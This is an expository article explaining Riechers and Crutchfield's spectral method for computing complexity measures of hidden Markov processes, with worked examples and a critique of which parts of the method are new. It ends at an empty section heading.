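# Riechers and Crutchfield's spectral method for hidden Markov processes, and its use in studying transformers

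## From a hidden Markov model to a matrix of belief updates

A hidden Markov model generates random sequences. It has a set of internal states, and at each step it moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol as it moves. An observer sees only the symbols. Such models are common in speech recognition, computational biology and finance. They are easy to write down but much harder to analyse. For a long time, researchers usually had to estimate from simulations how predictable a model's output was, or how much memory a good predictor of it would need. Between 2013 and 2018, Paul Riechers and James Crutchfield, physicists at the University of California at Davis, worked out exact formulas for these quantities. The formulas use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how an observer's beliefs about the hidden state change as symbols arrive. Riechers later used part of this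 mathematics in research on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

Four papers develop the method. *Exact Complexity* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers, 2013; published in *Physics Letters A* in 2016) gives the main formulas with little derivation, along with a supplement of many worked examples. *Beyond the Spectral Theorem* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2016; journal version 2018) provides the general mathematics, a way to compute functions of matrices that cannot be diagonalized. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity* (Riechers and Crutchfield, 2018) has two parts, both posted in 2017 and published in *Chaos* in 2018. Part I identifies which matrix to use for each question, and Part II derives the formulas in full generality.

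### Processes, models and beliefs

In these papers, a process is a random sequence of symbols together with the probability of every finite string. Most of the theory concerns stationary processes, in which each string has the same probability at every position in the sequence.

The Even Process, a standard example, is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length, so 0110 can occur but 010 cannot. No model with a fixed window of past symbols can generate it, because a run of 1s can be longer than any window, and whether a 0 can come next depends on whether the run so far is odd or even. Riechers and Crutchfield point out in Part II that a hidden Markov model (HMM) can generate it with only two states, A and B. In state A, the model emits a 0 with probability 1/2 and stays in A, or emits a 1 with probability 1/2 and moves to B. In state B, it always emits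 a 1 and returns to A.

One matrix per symbol holds all of this. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that a model in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j:

T(0) = [[1/2, 0], [0, 0]] and T(1) = [[0, 1/2], [1, 0]].

Their sum, T = [[1/2, 1/2], [1, 0]], gives the probabilities of moving between states, regardless of the symbols emitted. In the long run the model spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. T leaves this distribution, π = (2/3, 1/3), unchanged. Multiplying π by the matrices of a string's symbols in order, then adding up the entries of the result, gives the string's probability. For 010 the successive results are (1/3, 0), (0, 1/6) and (0, 0), so the string has probability zero, as expected.

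Many different HMMs can generate the same process. The ones useful for prediction are unifilar, meaning that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. Each process has a unique smallest unifilar model, called its ε-machine. Each state of the ε-machine is a group of pasts, and two pasts belong to the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. In the Even Process, pasts that contain a 0 form two groups, depending on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so the two-state model above is already the ε-machine.

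Now take an observer who has the right model and does not know which state it is in. The observer's belief state, η, is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols seen so far. (The papers of 2013 to 2018 mostly use the term "mixed state".) After seeing the symbol x, the observer moves to

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule. The numerator lists, for each state, the probability that the model emitted x and landed there. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the entries sum to one.

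The use of belief states is much older than the spectral method. Blackwell (1957), in *The entropy of functions of finite-state Markov chains*, expressed the randomness of a hidden Markov process as an integral over belief states. Crutchfield and colleagues credit him with this approach and add that nobody could then compute the measure inside the integral.

### The Even Process by hand

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, describe how to list every belief an observer can reach. The procedure starts from π, applies the update rule for each possible symbol, merges duplicates, and repeats until it finds no new beliefs. For the Even Process, it finishes quickly.

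Before any observation, the belief is (2/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is a 0, multiplying by T(0) gives (1/3, 0), so the symbol had probability 1/3 and the new belief is (1, 0), because only state A can emit a 0 and the model stays in A when it does. If the first symbol is a 1, multiplying by T(1) gives (1/3, 1/3), so the symbol had probability 2/3 and the new belief is (1/2, 1/2).

From (1/2, 1/2), a 0 occurs with probability 1/4 and again makes the observer certain of the state, with belief (1, 0). A 1 occurs with probability 3/4 and gives (1/2, 1/4), which normalizes to (2/3, 1/3). This is the initial belief, so after two 1s the observer knows no more about the current state than at the start. From (1, 0), a 0 leaves the belief unchanged and a 1 moves it to (0, 1), each with probability 1/2. From (0, 1), only a 1 can occur, and it returns the belief to (1, 0). The observer can therefore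 reach only four beliefs.

These four beliefs, with the moves between them, form a new HMM that generates the same process. It is the mixed-state presentation (MSP). Its transition matrix W has one row for each current belief and one column for each next belief:

| | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(2/3, 1/3)** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **(1/2, 1/2)** | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
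| **(1, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lower right corner is the original matrix T. Once the observer knows the state, each new symbol determines the next state, because the model is unifilar, so the observer always knows the state from then on. The top two rows are new and give the transitions from the observer's two uncertain beliefs. The observer alternates between these beliefs as long as only 1s arrive, and the first 0 reveals the state. The probability that no 0 has arrived halves with every two symbols (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2), so it approaches zero but never reaches it.

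The Even Process is simpler than most models. Jurgens and Crutchfield warn that the set of belief states is generically infinite, even when the model has only a handful of states. One of their examples has two states and is not unifilar, because one state can emit the same symbol and go to either state. A run of that symbol moves the observer from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3), then (1/4, 3/4), then (1/5, 4/5), and so on. The beliefs in that example are countable, but for models that are not unifilar the set is typically uncountable. This limits what "exact formulas" can mean. The 2013 paper treats only finite sets of belief states, and in Part I Riechers and Crutchfield restrict themselves to matrices with at most a countable infinity of eigenvalues.

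### Six measures and the questions they answer

The measures are all based on Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which gives uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has zero. Crutchfield and Feldman brought most of these measures into one framework in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (2001), more than a decade before the spectral work.

The entropy rate h measures how random a process is. It is the uncertainty per symbol that remains after an observer has seen an unlimited past. It is 1 bit for fair coin flips, 0 for any repeating pattern, and 2/3 of a bit for the Even Process.

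The myopic entropy rate h(L) measures how random the process looks to an observer with a short memory. It is the uncertainty about the L-th symbol given only the L−1 before it. If H(L) is the entropy of strings of length L, then h(L) = H(L) − H(L−1). h(L) is never less than the entropy rate h. The difference, h(L) − h, is regularity that the observer misses and so counts as randomness, hence the title of Crutchfield and Feldman's paper, "Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed".

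The excess entropy E is the amount of information about the future that the past contains. It equals the sum of the surpluses, E = Σ [h(L) − h], with L running from 1 to infinity.

The statistical complexity C measures how much information an optimal predictor must store. It is the entropy of the ε-machine's long-run distribution over its states. C is never smaller than E, and it can be larger because an optimal predictor sometimes has to store more information than the past and future share.

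The synchronization information S measures the total uncertainty an observer works through to find the hidden state. It is the sum of ℋ(L) over all L from 0 upwards, where ℋ(L) is the observer's average uncertainty about the ε-machine's state after seeing L symbols. The first term, ℋ(0), is C.

Crutchfield and Feldman introduced the transient information, **T** = Σ L[h(L) − h], which measures how hard it is to reach the point where the process looks no more random than it is. (The bold letter distinguishes it from the transition matrix T.) **T** differs from E in the factor L, which gives more weight to regularities that show up only in long strings.

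Crutchfield and Feldman's repeating sequences suggest that **T** is useful alongside E, because it can distinguish sequences with the same E. Every sequence of period five has an excess entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, since the only thing to remember is the position in the cycle. But **T** is 4.07 for the repeating block 11000, 4.87 for 10101 and 5.27 for 10000. The last is the hardest to synchronize to by this measure, because a run of 0s gives little information about the position in the cycle. For repeating sequences, **T** equals S.

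### Which matrix for which question

Each of these quantities depends on how something changes from step to step, which a matrix can describe. In Part I, Riechers and Crutchfield show that which matrix to use depends on the question being asked.

Ordinary correlation has the fewest requirements, since it can be computed from any HMM of the process and doesn't involve beliefs. To find how a symbol relates to another one L steps later, we ignore the symbols between them, which means summing over every possible string in the gap. Summing T(x) over all symbols gives T, so the sum over the gap is a power of T.

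Predictability is different because the observer uses the symbols in between, and averaging over them too early destroys the information they carry. After one symbol of the Even Process, the observer believes (1/2, 1/2) with probability 2/3 and (1, 0) with probability 1/3. The average of those beliefs is (2/3, 1/3), which is what the observer believed before seeing any symbol. The entropy of this average differs from the average entropy of the two beliefs, so the calculation has to track each belief separately, as W does. W also makes the calculation linear. The update rule for a single belief is nonlinear because it involves a division, but the probabilities of holding each belief evolve through multiplication by W.

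The measures h(L), E and **T** can be computed from the MSP of any model of the process, because they concern uncertainty about the next symbol, which is the same for every correct model. C and S, which measure the resources needed for prediction, concern uncertainty about the state, and different models have different states. Riechers and Crutchfield therefore compute C and S from the MSP of the ε-machine, the one model determined by the process itself. They conjecture that no other model of the process would give a smaller synchronization total.

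Whichever matrix is used, the answer contains a single power of it if the question is about one moment, and a sum of its powers if the question is about the total of contributions from all moments.

| What one wants to know about | Matrix | At one moment | Added up over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between symbols | T of any HMM | correlation at distance L | power spectrum |
| Predictability | W of any model's MSP | h(L) | E, **T** |
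| Cost of optimal prediction | W of the ε-machine's MSP | ℋ(L), with C = ℋ(0) | S |

The case of h(L) shows what the matrix buys. Let δ be a row vector with all its weight on the starting belief, (1, 0, 0, 0) for the Even Process, and let u be a column listing the entropy of the next symbol under each belief. Then

h(L) = δW^(L−1)u.

Multiplying by W^(L−1) updates the observer's beliefs over L−1 symbols, and multiplying by u then gives the uncertainty that remains. Replacing u with a column v that lists the entropy of each belief itself, and W^(L−1) with W^L, gives ℋ(L) = δW^L v.

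The direct way to compute h(L) is to list every string of length L, compute each string's probability and take the entropy, but the number of strings grows exponentially with L. The Even Process has about 3.5 million strings of length 30, even without the forbidden ones. With W, the same calculation takes 29 multiplications by a four-by-four matrix, plus one more for each further symbol. Riechers and Crutchfield say that, in general, the amount of computation is proportional to L times the alphabet size to the power L for the direct method, and to L times the cube of the number of belief states with W. W therefore saves computation when strings lead back to the same few beliefs, as they do here. If nearly every string led to its own belief, W would grow as fast as the list of strings and save little.

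Calculating E requires a sum over time, but the sum of all powers of W is infinite because the observer always holds some belief, so every row of every power adds up to one. The sum becomes finite after subtracting, at each step, the part that persists forever. Adding terms numerically until they become negligible gives an approximation. An exact value requires splitting W into parts whose powers have a known form, and the textbook method for this often fails because W has too few independent eigenvectors.

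## Decomposing a matrix that cannot be diagonalized

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An n-by-n matrix is diagonalizable if it has n linearly independent eigenvectors. Every vector is then a sum of pieces along those eigenvectors, and applying the matrix L times multiplies each piece by the L-th power of its eigenvalue.

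The spectral theorem guarantees that a matrix can be diagonalized if it is normal, meaning that it commutes with its own conjugate transpose. Symmetric matrices and the Hermitian matrices of quantum mechanics are normal. The left eigenvectors (rows) of a normal matrix are the conjugate transposes of its right eigenvectors (columns), and a function can be applied to the matrix by applying it to each eigenvalue. But Riechers and Crutchfield point out in *Beyond the Spectral Theorem* that almost no Markov chain has a normal transition matrix.

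### Why the belief matrix falls outside the theorem

Each row of W sums to one, so a column of ones is a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If W were normal, a row of ones would also be a left eigenvector, and W would leave a uniform distribution over beliefs unchanged. That is impossible when the observer leaves some beliefs and never returns to them, as happens with the two uncertain beliefs of the Even Process, so W is not normal in these cases.

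Many matrices that are not normal can still be diagonalized, including the Even Process matrix. Its eigenvalues are 1, −1/2 and ±√(1/2), all different, and eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are always independent. Diagonalization fails because of beliefs that the observer can hold only once.

In Part II, Riechers and Crutchfield analyze a process that has such a belief. The process joins the blocks 0, 11 and 220 in random order, choosing 11 with probability p and 220 with probability q. If the first symbol is a 2, the observer does not know whether it is the first or second 2 of its block. The next symbol reveals which it was, and the observer never returns to this belief.

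The probability of holding that belief is zero at the start, positive after one symbol, and zero from then on. A weighted sum of powers of finitely many nonzero eigenvalues cannot produce this sequence, because if such a sum is zero at every step from some point on, it is zero at every step. So W must have an eigenvalue of zero. W also cannot be diagonalizable, because a zero eigenvalue of a diagonalizable matrix contributes only at L = 0, and this contribution has to appear at L = 1.

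In suitable coordinates, every square matrix consists of Jordan blocks along the diagonal, each with one eigenvalue repeated on its diagonal and 1s just above. The matrix is diagonalizable exactly when all the blocks have size one. A block of size two with eigenvalue zero is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which is nonzero but has a square of zero. The index of an eigenvalue, written ν, is the size of its largest block. In the block process, the zero eigenvalue of W has index 2.

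The matrix W can be nondiagonalizable even when the original model's matrix T is diagonalizable. For the block process, the four-state ε-machine's T is diagonalizable except when p = 2√q − q, but the eight-belief W is nondiagonalizable for every p and q. Riechers and Crutchfield find the same in a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Its five-state T is diagonalizable, but its MSP has 31 uncertain beliefs and five certain ones, and the zero eigenvalue of the 36-by-36 W has index 2. If a process depends only on its last R symbols, all the uncertain beliefs lie on one-way branches, and the index of the zero eigenvalue for the ε-machine's MSP equals R.

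Nondiagonalizable matrices matter because the structure of a process can require them, even though a tiny random change to a matrix's entries almost always separates repeated eigenvalues. Riechers and Crutchfield give the example of the Poisson process, the standard model of counting events that occur at random at a constant rate r. Its rate matrix, cut off at some large count, has a single eigenvalue, −r, and a single Jordan block as large as the matrix. Letting the rate vary over time leaves the Jordan block intact. A change that broke it up, such as making the rate depend on the count, would describe a different process. The same reasoning applies to the block process, where no choice of p and q allows the observer to return to the one-time belief.

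### Index and projection operators in a small example

A chain of three states is enough to show the whole method. From here on, A stands for a matrix and not for a hidden state:

A = [[0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1]].

The first state always leads to the second, the second to the third, and the third to itself. The eigenvalues are 1, with index 1, and 0, with index 2.

This is a matrix exercise, not the MSP of a stationary process. In a stationary process, the observer's possible beliefs after one symbol average out to the starting belief, so the observer cannot move with certainty to a different belief.

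The resolvent of A is the matrix (zI − A)^(−1), where z is a complex variable and I is the identity matrix. It exists except when z is an eigenvalue. For the chain it is

[[1/z, 1/z², 1/(z²(z−1))], [0, 1/z, 1/(z(z−1))], [0, 0, 1/(z−1)]].

Two of the entries mix the eigenvalues, and partial fractions separate them: 1/(z(z−1)) = 1/(z−1) − 1/z, and 1/(z²(z−1)) = 1/(z−1) − 1/z − 1/z². Collecting terms gives

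(zI − A)^(−1) = A₁/(z−1) + A₀/z + N/z²,

with A₁ = [[0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1]], A₀ = [[1, 0, −1], [0, 1, −1], [0, 0, 0]] and N = [[0, 1, −1], [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 0]].

The residue of a function at a point λ is the coefficient of 1/(z−λ) in its expansion there. The projection operator of an eigenvalue λ, written A_λ, is the residue of the resolvent at λ, taken entry by entry. The chain has two, A₁ and A₀. They add up to the identity, each equals its own square, and their product is zero, so multiplying a vector by A_λ keeps the part that belongs to λ and discards the rest. For any transition matrix, each row of the projection operator for eigenvalue 1 sums to one, and each row of the others sums to zero, because probability is conserved.

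The index ν of an eigenvalue λ is also the highest power of 1/(z−λ) in the resolvent. Here the highest power of 1/z is 2, so the eigenvalue 0 has index 2. The extra matrix N equals A₀A. In general, the coefficient of 1/(z−λ)^(m+1) is A_λ(A−λI)^m, with m running from 0 to ν−1.

### Three ways to apply a function to a matrix

The unfinished sum over time from section one, I + W + W² + …, is the function 1/(1−z) applied to W. Whether it has a value depends on how we define a function of a matrix.

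The oldest definition substitutes the matrix into the function's Taylor series. This works for the exponential, whose series converges everywhere. For a function with a pole (a point a near which it grows without bound like 1/(z−a)^n), the series converges only if every eigenvalue is closer to the centre of the expansion than the nearest pole is. For example, the series 1 + z + z² + … diverges for a matrix with eigenvalue 2, although 1/(1−z) equals −1 at z = 2.

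The holomorphic functional calculus, which Riechers and Crutchfield trace to a 1943 paper by Nelson Dunford, avoids the series. It needs only the function and its derivatives at the eigenvalues:

f(A) = Σ_λ Σ_m [f^(m)(λ)/m!] A_λ(A−λI)^m,

where m again runs from 0 to ν−1 and f^(m) is the m-th derivative. If A is diagonalizable, only m = 0 remains and the formula reduces to Σ f(λ)A_λ. The calculus fails when f has a pole at an eigenvalue. That is exactly the case here, since 1/(1−z) has a pole at 1 and every transition matrix has 1 as an eigenvalue.

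Riechers and Crutchfield's meromorphic functional calculus keeps the formula but replaces f^(m)(λ)/m! with the residue of f(z)/(z−λ)^(m+1) at λ. The two are equal where f is analytic, but the residue also exists where f has a pole. It is the coefficient of (z−λ)^m in the Laurent expansion of f around λ, so the calculus in effect drops the terms that diverge at λ and keeps the others.

Applied to 1/(1−z), this removes the entire contribution of eigenvalue 1, because the function's expansion around 1 is only a pole term. That eliminates the persistent part of W and leaves the transient part. The calculus also breaks an ordinary rule of algebra. Although 1/z times z is 1, the matrix versions of these functions do not multiply to the identity when the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The calculus requires that the matrix have at most countably many eigenvalues and that any singularity of f at an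 eigenvalue be isolated.

### Powers, term by term

With f(z) = z^L, the calculus gives a formula for every power of a matrix:

A^L = Σ_(λ≠0) Σ_m C(L, m) λ^(L−m) A_λ(A−λI)^m + Σ_m δ(L, m) A₀A^m.

C(L, m) is the binomial coefficient, and δ(L, m) is 1 when L = m and 0 otherwise. The last sum is present only if zero is an eigenvalue.

A nonzero eigenvalue λ of index 1 contributes λ^L times a fixed matrix to the Lth power of the original matrix. If λ has magnitude below one, this contribution decays exponentially, alternating in sign if λ is negative and oscillating if λ is complex. If λ has magnitude one, the contribution does not decay. In a transition matrix, all eigenvalues of magnitude one have index 1, and those not equal to 1 correspond to exact periodic cycles.

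A nonzero eigenvalue of index 2 adds a term proportional to Lλ^(L−1) to T^L, and higher indices add higher powers of L. The block process has such an eigenvalue in the exceptional case p = 2√q − q. For example, when q = 0.16 and p = 0.64, T has a repeated eigenvalue of −0.4, so its powers contain the sequence 1, −0.8, 0.48, −0.256 as well as the plain powers of −0.4. The Poisson process, which runs in continuous time, is the extreme case, with a single very large Jordan block. This block produces the terms (rt)^n e^(−rt)/n!, each a power of t times an exponential, which are the Poisson probabilities of n events in time t. Riechers and Crutchfield derive them directly, without the usual limit of binomial distributions.

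Zero eigenvalues can contribute only at steps 0 to ν−1. Riechers and Crutchfield call this contribution ephemeral in Part II. In a belief matrix, it describes uncertainty that the observer resolves within a fixed number of symbols, while the nonzero eigenvalues describe uncertainty that lingers.

For the toy chain, the formula gives A⁰ = A₁ + A₀ = I. At L = 1 it gives A₁ + A₀A, which equals A = [[0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1], [0, 0, 1]]. From L = 2 onwards only A₁ remains. Its rows are all (0, 0, 1), which matches the result of squaring A by hand and means that the chain is in the third state after two steps, wherever it starts.

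### Inverting a matrix that has no inverse

A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, meaning that it has no ordinary inverse. The calculus still gives it a power of −1. Take f(z) = 1/z. At a nonzero eigenvalue, the coefficient is (−1)^m/λ^(m+1), as usual. At zero, it is the residue of 1/z^(m+2), which is zero for every m, because the function contains no 1/z term. The result is

A^D = Σ_(λ≠0) Σ_m (−1)^m λ^(−1−m) A_λ(A−λI)^m.

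This is the Drazin inverse, A^D, which inverts A on its nonzero eigenvalues and sends the rest to zero. If A has no zero eigenvalue, A^D is the ordinary inverse. Otherwise AA^D = I − A₀, so the rule of algebra fails. The usual definition has three conditions: A^D commutes with A, A^D A A^D = A^D, and A^ν A^D A = A^ν, where ν is the index of zero. Riechers and Crutchfield check that their formula meets all three. The better-known Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse is generally a different matrix and need not commute with A.

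The case that matters for prediction is I − W. The eigenvalue 1 of W becomes the eigenvalue 0 of I − W, with the same projection operator, W₁, and index 1. On the part of the space that W₁ picks out, I − W is zero and W₁ acts as the identity. On the rest, W₁ is zero. Adding W₁ to I − W therefore fills in exactly the missing part and makes the matrix invertible, without disturbing anything else. Inverting the sum and then taking W₁ away again gives

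(I − W)^D = [I − (W − W₁)]^(−1) − W₁.

The same matrix is the sum of W^L − W₁ over all L from 0 upwards, where subtracting W₁ removes the part that persists over time. For L ≥ 1, W^L − W₁ equals (W − W₁)^L, and at L = 0 it equals (W − W₁)^0 − W₁. The sum is therefore the geometric series of W − W₁, minus W₁, which is the formula above. The series converges if 1 is the only eigenvalue of magnitude one. If W also has periodic cycles, the full matrix sum keeps oscillating. In Part II, Riechers and Crutchfield expect the observer's starting belief in a stationary process to have no component along those cycles, though they don't prove it there.

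For the toy chain, I − (A − A₁) is [[1, −1, 1], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]. Its inverse is [[1, 1, −1], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]], and subtracting A₁ leaves

(I − A)^D = [[1, 1, −2], [0, 1, −1], [0, 0, 0]].

The first row shows that, compared with a chain that is always in the third state, a chain that starts in the first state spends one more step in the first state, one more in the second, and two fewer in the third. Adding (I − A₁) and (A − A₁), the only nonzero terms of the infinite sum, gives the same matrix.

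### Finding the projection operators

Everything above requires the projection operators, and there are several ways to compute them. Taking residues of the resolvent always works, and is convenient when the matrix is small or has so many zeros that the inverse of zI − A is easy to write down. For a 36-by-36 belief matrix, inverting zI − A with z left as a symbol is laborious.

Eigenvectors are the natural choice when they are already known. If an eigenvalue occurs only once, its projection operator is the right eigenvector times the left eigenvector, divided by the left times the right, which is a number. For eigenvalue 1 of the toy chain, a column of ones times the row (0, 0, 1) gives A₁. The formula fails for eigenvalue 0 because the right eigenvector is (1, 0, 0) and the left is (0, 1, −1), so the divisor is zero.

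We can solve this problem with generalized eigenvectors, which A − λI maps to ordinary eigenvectors. Here (0, 1, 0) is a right generalized eigenvector and (1, 0, −1) is a left one. A₀ is the sum of two products, each pairing an ordinary eigenvector with the generalized eigenvector from the other side. Riechers and Crutchfield use eigenvectors for the block process, where p and q remain as symbols and the eigenvectors of T provide part of the eigenvectors of W.

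The product formula in *Beyond the Spectral Theorem* needs neither eigenvectors nor an inverse. If λ has index 1, then

A_λ = Π_(ζ≠λ) [(A − ζI)/(λ − ζ)]^(ν_ζ),

where ζ runs over the other eigenvalues and ν_ζ is the index of each. Using too large an exponent does no harm, so it is enough to know how often each eigenvalue repeats. For the toy chain, A₁ is simply A².

The product formula does not apply to an eigenvalue of higher index. But if there is only one such eigenvalue, its projection operator is the identity minus all the other projection operators, as in A₀ = I − A₁. Riechers and Crutchfield say that the matrices of prediction most commonly have zero as their only eigenvalue of higher index, and they call such matrices "almost diagonalizable". For these matrices, using the product formula and then subtracting is usually the shortest method and is easy to automate.

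These procedures assume exact arithmetic. On a computer, a rounding error of 10^(−16) can split a zero eigenvalue of index 2 into two eigenvalues of size around 10^(−8), and software then needs a rule for whether to treat them as zero. Riechers and Crutchfield acknowledge this kind of sensitivity but do not address numerical implementation.

### How much of this was new

Much of the mathematics is older than these papers. Besides the 1943 calculus, Riechers and Crutchfield credit Dunford with the decomposition of a matrix into a diagonalizable part and a part that becomes zero when raised to some power. Michael Drazin introduced the Drazin inverse in 1958. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) is built around a "fundamental matrix", Z = (I − T + T₁)^(−1), so the formula for (I − W)^D is Z − T₁ with W in place of T. Riechers and Crutchfield note this connection and describe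 the related results as well known.

In 1975, Carl Meyer showed that the group inverse of I − T can replace the fundamental matrix throughout the theory of finite Markov chains, even when T is not diagonalizable. The group inverse is the Drazin inverse in the case where the eigenvalue zero has index 1. A finite W is also the transition matrix of a Markov chain, so anyone who had written down W in 1975 could have computed (I − W)^D without a new calculus.

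The 2016 abstract nevertheless describes the Drazin inverse as "previously only defined axiomatically", which is too strong. The holomorphic calculus allows a function to follow different formulas near different eigenvalues, so one can take 1/z near the nonzero eigenvalues and 0 near zero. This function has no pole at any eigenvalue, and applying it to A gives the Drazin inverse. J. J. Koliha wrote the inverse this way in a 1996 paper that extended it to a wider class of operators. The 2016 version of *Beyond the Spectral Theorem* cites neither Koliha nor Meyer's 1975 article.

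Riechers and Crutchfield cite three earlier extensions of the calculus to functions with poles, by Gindler, Nagy and Bermúdez, and observe that these exclude poles at the eigenvalues. They say they know of no earlier calculus that allows them. For finite matrices, though, their extension is modest, because dropping the terms that blow up at each eigenvalue and then applying the 1943 formula always gives the same answer as their calculus. The new calculus provides one rule that covers all cases, so nobody has to devise a substitute function for each problem.

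The abstract also claims "the first full treatment of arbitrary powers of an operator", and the paper states its formula for any complex L. But the calculus's conditions don't cover fractional powers of a singular matrix, because a fractional power of z has a branch point at zero rather than an isolated pole. The formula does hold for positive and negative integer powers, which are the only ones prediction needs.

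Some smaller results may well be original. Riechers and Crutchfield believe the product formula is, although it involves only a polynomial and so also follows from the older calculus. They also extend Uriel Rothblum's 1976 formula for the Drazin inverse, (I − A₀)(A + cA₀)^(−1) with c = −1, to every nonzero c. The more substantial step was to apply this mathematics to the belief matrix. Kemeny and Snell's fundamental matrix gives only a total over time, while the spectral decomposition separates that total into contributions from individual eigenvalues. It also shows which part of an observer's uncertainty ends after a fixed number of symbols and which part fades gradually.

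## Computing the complexity measures and reading the result

The excess entropy E is the sum of the surpluses h(L) − h, and W provides both terms. The first is h(L) = δW^(L−1)u. As L grows, only the part of W that belongs to eigenvalue 1 survives, so the entropy rate is h = δW₁u. Subtracting and summing over all L gives

E = δ[(I − W₁) + (W − W₁) + (W² − W₁) + …]u = δ(I − W)^D u.

The bracket is the infinite sum that the Drazin inverse evaluates. Before 2013, according to Crutchfield and colleagues, the only general closed form for E was computed by comparing the ε-machine of a process with that of the same process run backwards. The new formula uses only the forward process.

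The synchronization information has the same form, with the entropies of the beliefs in place of the entropies of the next symbol:

S = δ(I − W)^D v.

Here W must come from the ε-machine's MSP. The sum is finite only if the observer's uncertainty about the state falls to zero, which Riechers and Crutchfield say always happens for a finite ε-machine. With other models, some uncertainty can remain forever, and the formula then sums only the uncertainty above that remaining level.

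The transient information **T** weights each surplus by L. Since 1 + 2x + 3x² + … = 1/(1−x)², the Drazin inverse appears twice: **T** = δ[(I − W)^D]²u. If W is diagonalizable, the formulas for E and **T** reduce to sums over the eigenvalues other than 1,

E = Σ w_λ/(1−λ) and **T** = Σ w_λ/(1−λ)²,

where the weight w_λ = δW_λu is the amount that the eigenvalue contributes to h(1). The only difference is the square.

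### The Even Process completed

For the Even Process, the first row of (I − W)^D is (2, 4/3, −2, −4/3). The positive entries are the expected numbers of visits to the two uncertain beliefs. The observer starts at (2/3, 1/3) and returns after each visit with probability 1/2, so it makes two visits on average, including the first. Each visit leads to (1/2, 1/2) with probability 2/3, so the observer visits that belief 4/3 times on average. The negative entries show how many fewer visits the two certain beliefs receive, on average, than they would at their long-run shares.

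The entropies of the next symbol under the four beliefs are 0.918, 0.811, 1 and 0 bits, so

E = 2(0.918) + (4/3)(0.811) − 2 = 0.918 bits.

The beliefs have entropies of 0.918, 1, 0 and 0 bits, so S = 2(0.918) + 4/3 = 3.170 bits. In exact form, E = log₂3 − 2/3 and S = 2log₂3. Crutchfield and colleagues obtain the same values from the eigenvalues, along with h = 2/3, C = log₂3 − 2/3 and **T** = 2log₂3.

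The eigenvalues show where the totals come from:

| Eigenvalue | Weight | Share of E | Share of **T** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071 | 0.2726 | 0.9306 | 3.1771 |
| −1/√2 ≈ −0.7071 | −0.0209 | −0.0123 | −0.0072 |
| −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.918 | 3.170 |

The first two eigenvalues have the same magnitude, but the positive one accounts for nearly all of the total. Its weight is thirteen times as large, and its contributions to successive h(L) all have the same sign, whereas those of the negative eigenvalue alternate and mostly cancel. As Riechers and Crutchfield warn, eigenvalues close to 1 have the most potential to contribute, but whether they do depends on their weights.

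The weights can also be checked against direct calculation. They give h(1) = 2/3 + 0.2726 − 0.0209 = 0.918, which is the entropy of a symbol with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. For two symbols they give h(2) = 2/3 + 0.7071 × (0.2726 + 0.0209) = 0.874, which matches the value from the belief table, (2/3)(0.811) + (1/3)(1).

C equals E and S equals **T** here because the future of the Even Process eventually reveals the current state. The number of 1s before the next 0 is even from one state and odd from the other. Everything the predictor stores is therefore information that the past shares with the future, so C = E. By the same reasoning, after any number of observations, ℋ(L) equals the sum of all the surpluses still to come. S is the sum of ℋ(L) over all L, so it counts the first surplus once, the second twice and so on, which is the definition of **T**.

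By contrast, the process built from the blocks 0, 11 and 220 has C = 1.83 bits, E = 1.62, S = 3.70 and **T** = 3.49 when p = 1/2 and q = 1/3. Riechers and Crutchfield's published expression for C − E is wrong for this process. It gives −0.76 bits at these values, but C can never be smaller than E. Subtracting their formula for E from their formula for C gives the right answer, 0.21.

### A missing term in the Tent Map

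The eigenvalue sums above assume that W is diagonalizable, as does the main text of the 2013 paper. If an eigenvalue λ has an index ν greater than 1, the sum for E must also include the terms δW_λ(W−λI)^m u/(1−λ)^(m+1) for m from 1 to ν−1, and the sum for S must include the same terms with v in place of u. Omitting these terms can give a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

The 2013 supplement gives the example of the Tent Map, a chaotic system that maps each number x between 0 and 1 to a · min(x, 1−x). Recording whether each number lies below or above 1/2 produces a binary sequence. For a ≈ 1.769, the sequence has a four-state ε-machine, and its MSP has ten beliefs, six of them uncertain. The zero eigenvalue of W has index 2, so S includes the extra term δW₀Wv.

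Crutchfield and colleagues include the term and find S ≈ 3.880 bits. The diagonalizable formula omits it and gives 3.906 bits. The difference of 0.026 bits is less than one percent and could be mistaken for numerical error. Summing the observer's uncertainty at each step (1.732 + 0.887 + 0.568 + 0.292 + ...) confirms the first value, because the sum converges to 3.880.

S and E can be computed without eigenvalues. If Q is the block of W that covers only the uncertain beliefs, then I − Q has an ordinary inverse, and S is the starting row times (I − Q)^(−1) times the belief entropies. A standard linear solver can compute this whether or not W is diagonalizable. E can be computed in the same way using I − W + W₁, with h subtracted at the end. The spectral decomposition is worth the extra work when the aim is to understand why S or E has the value it does.

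### What the eigenvalues reveal

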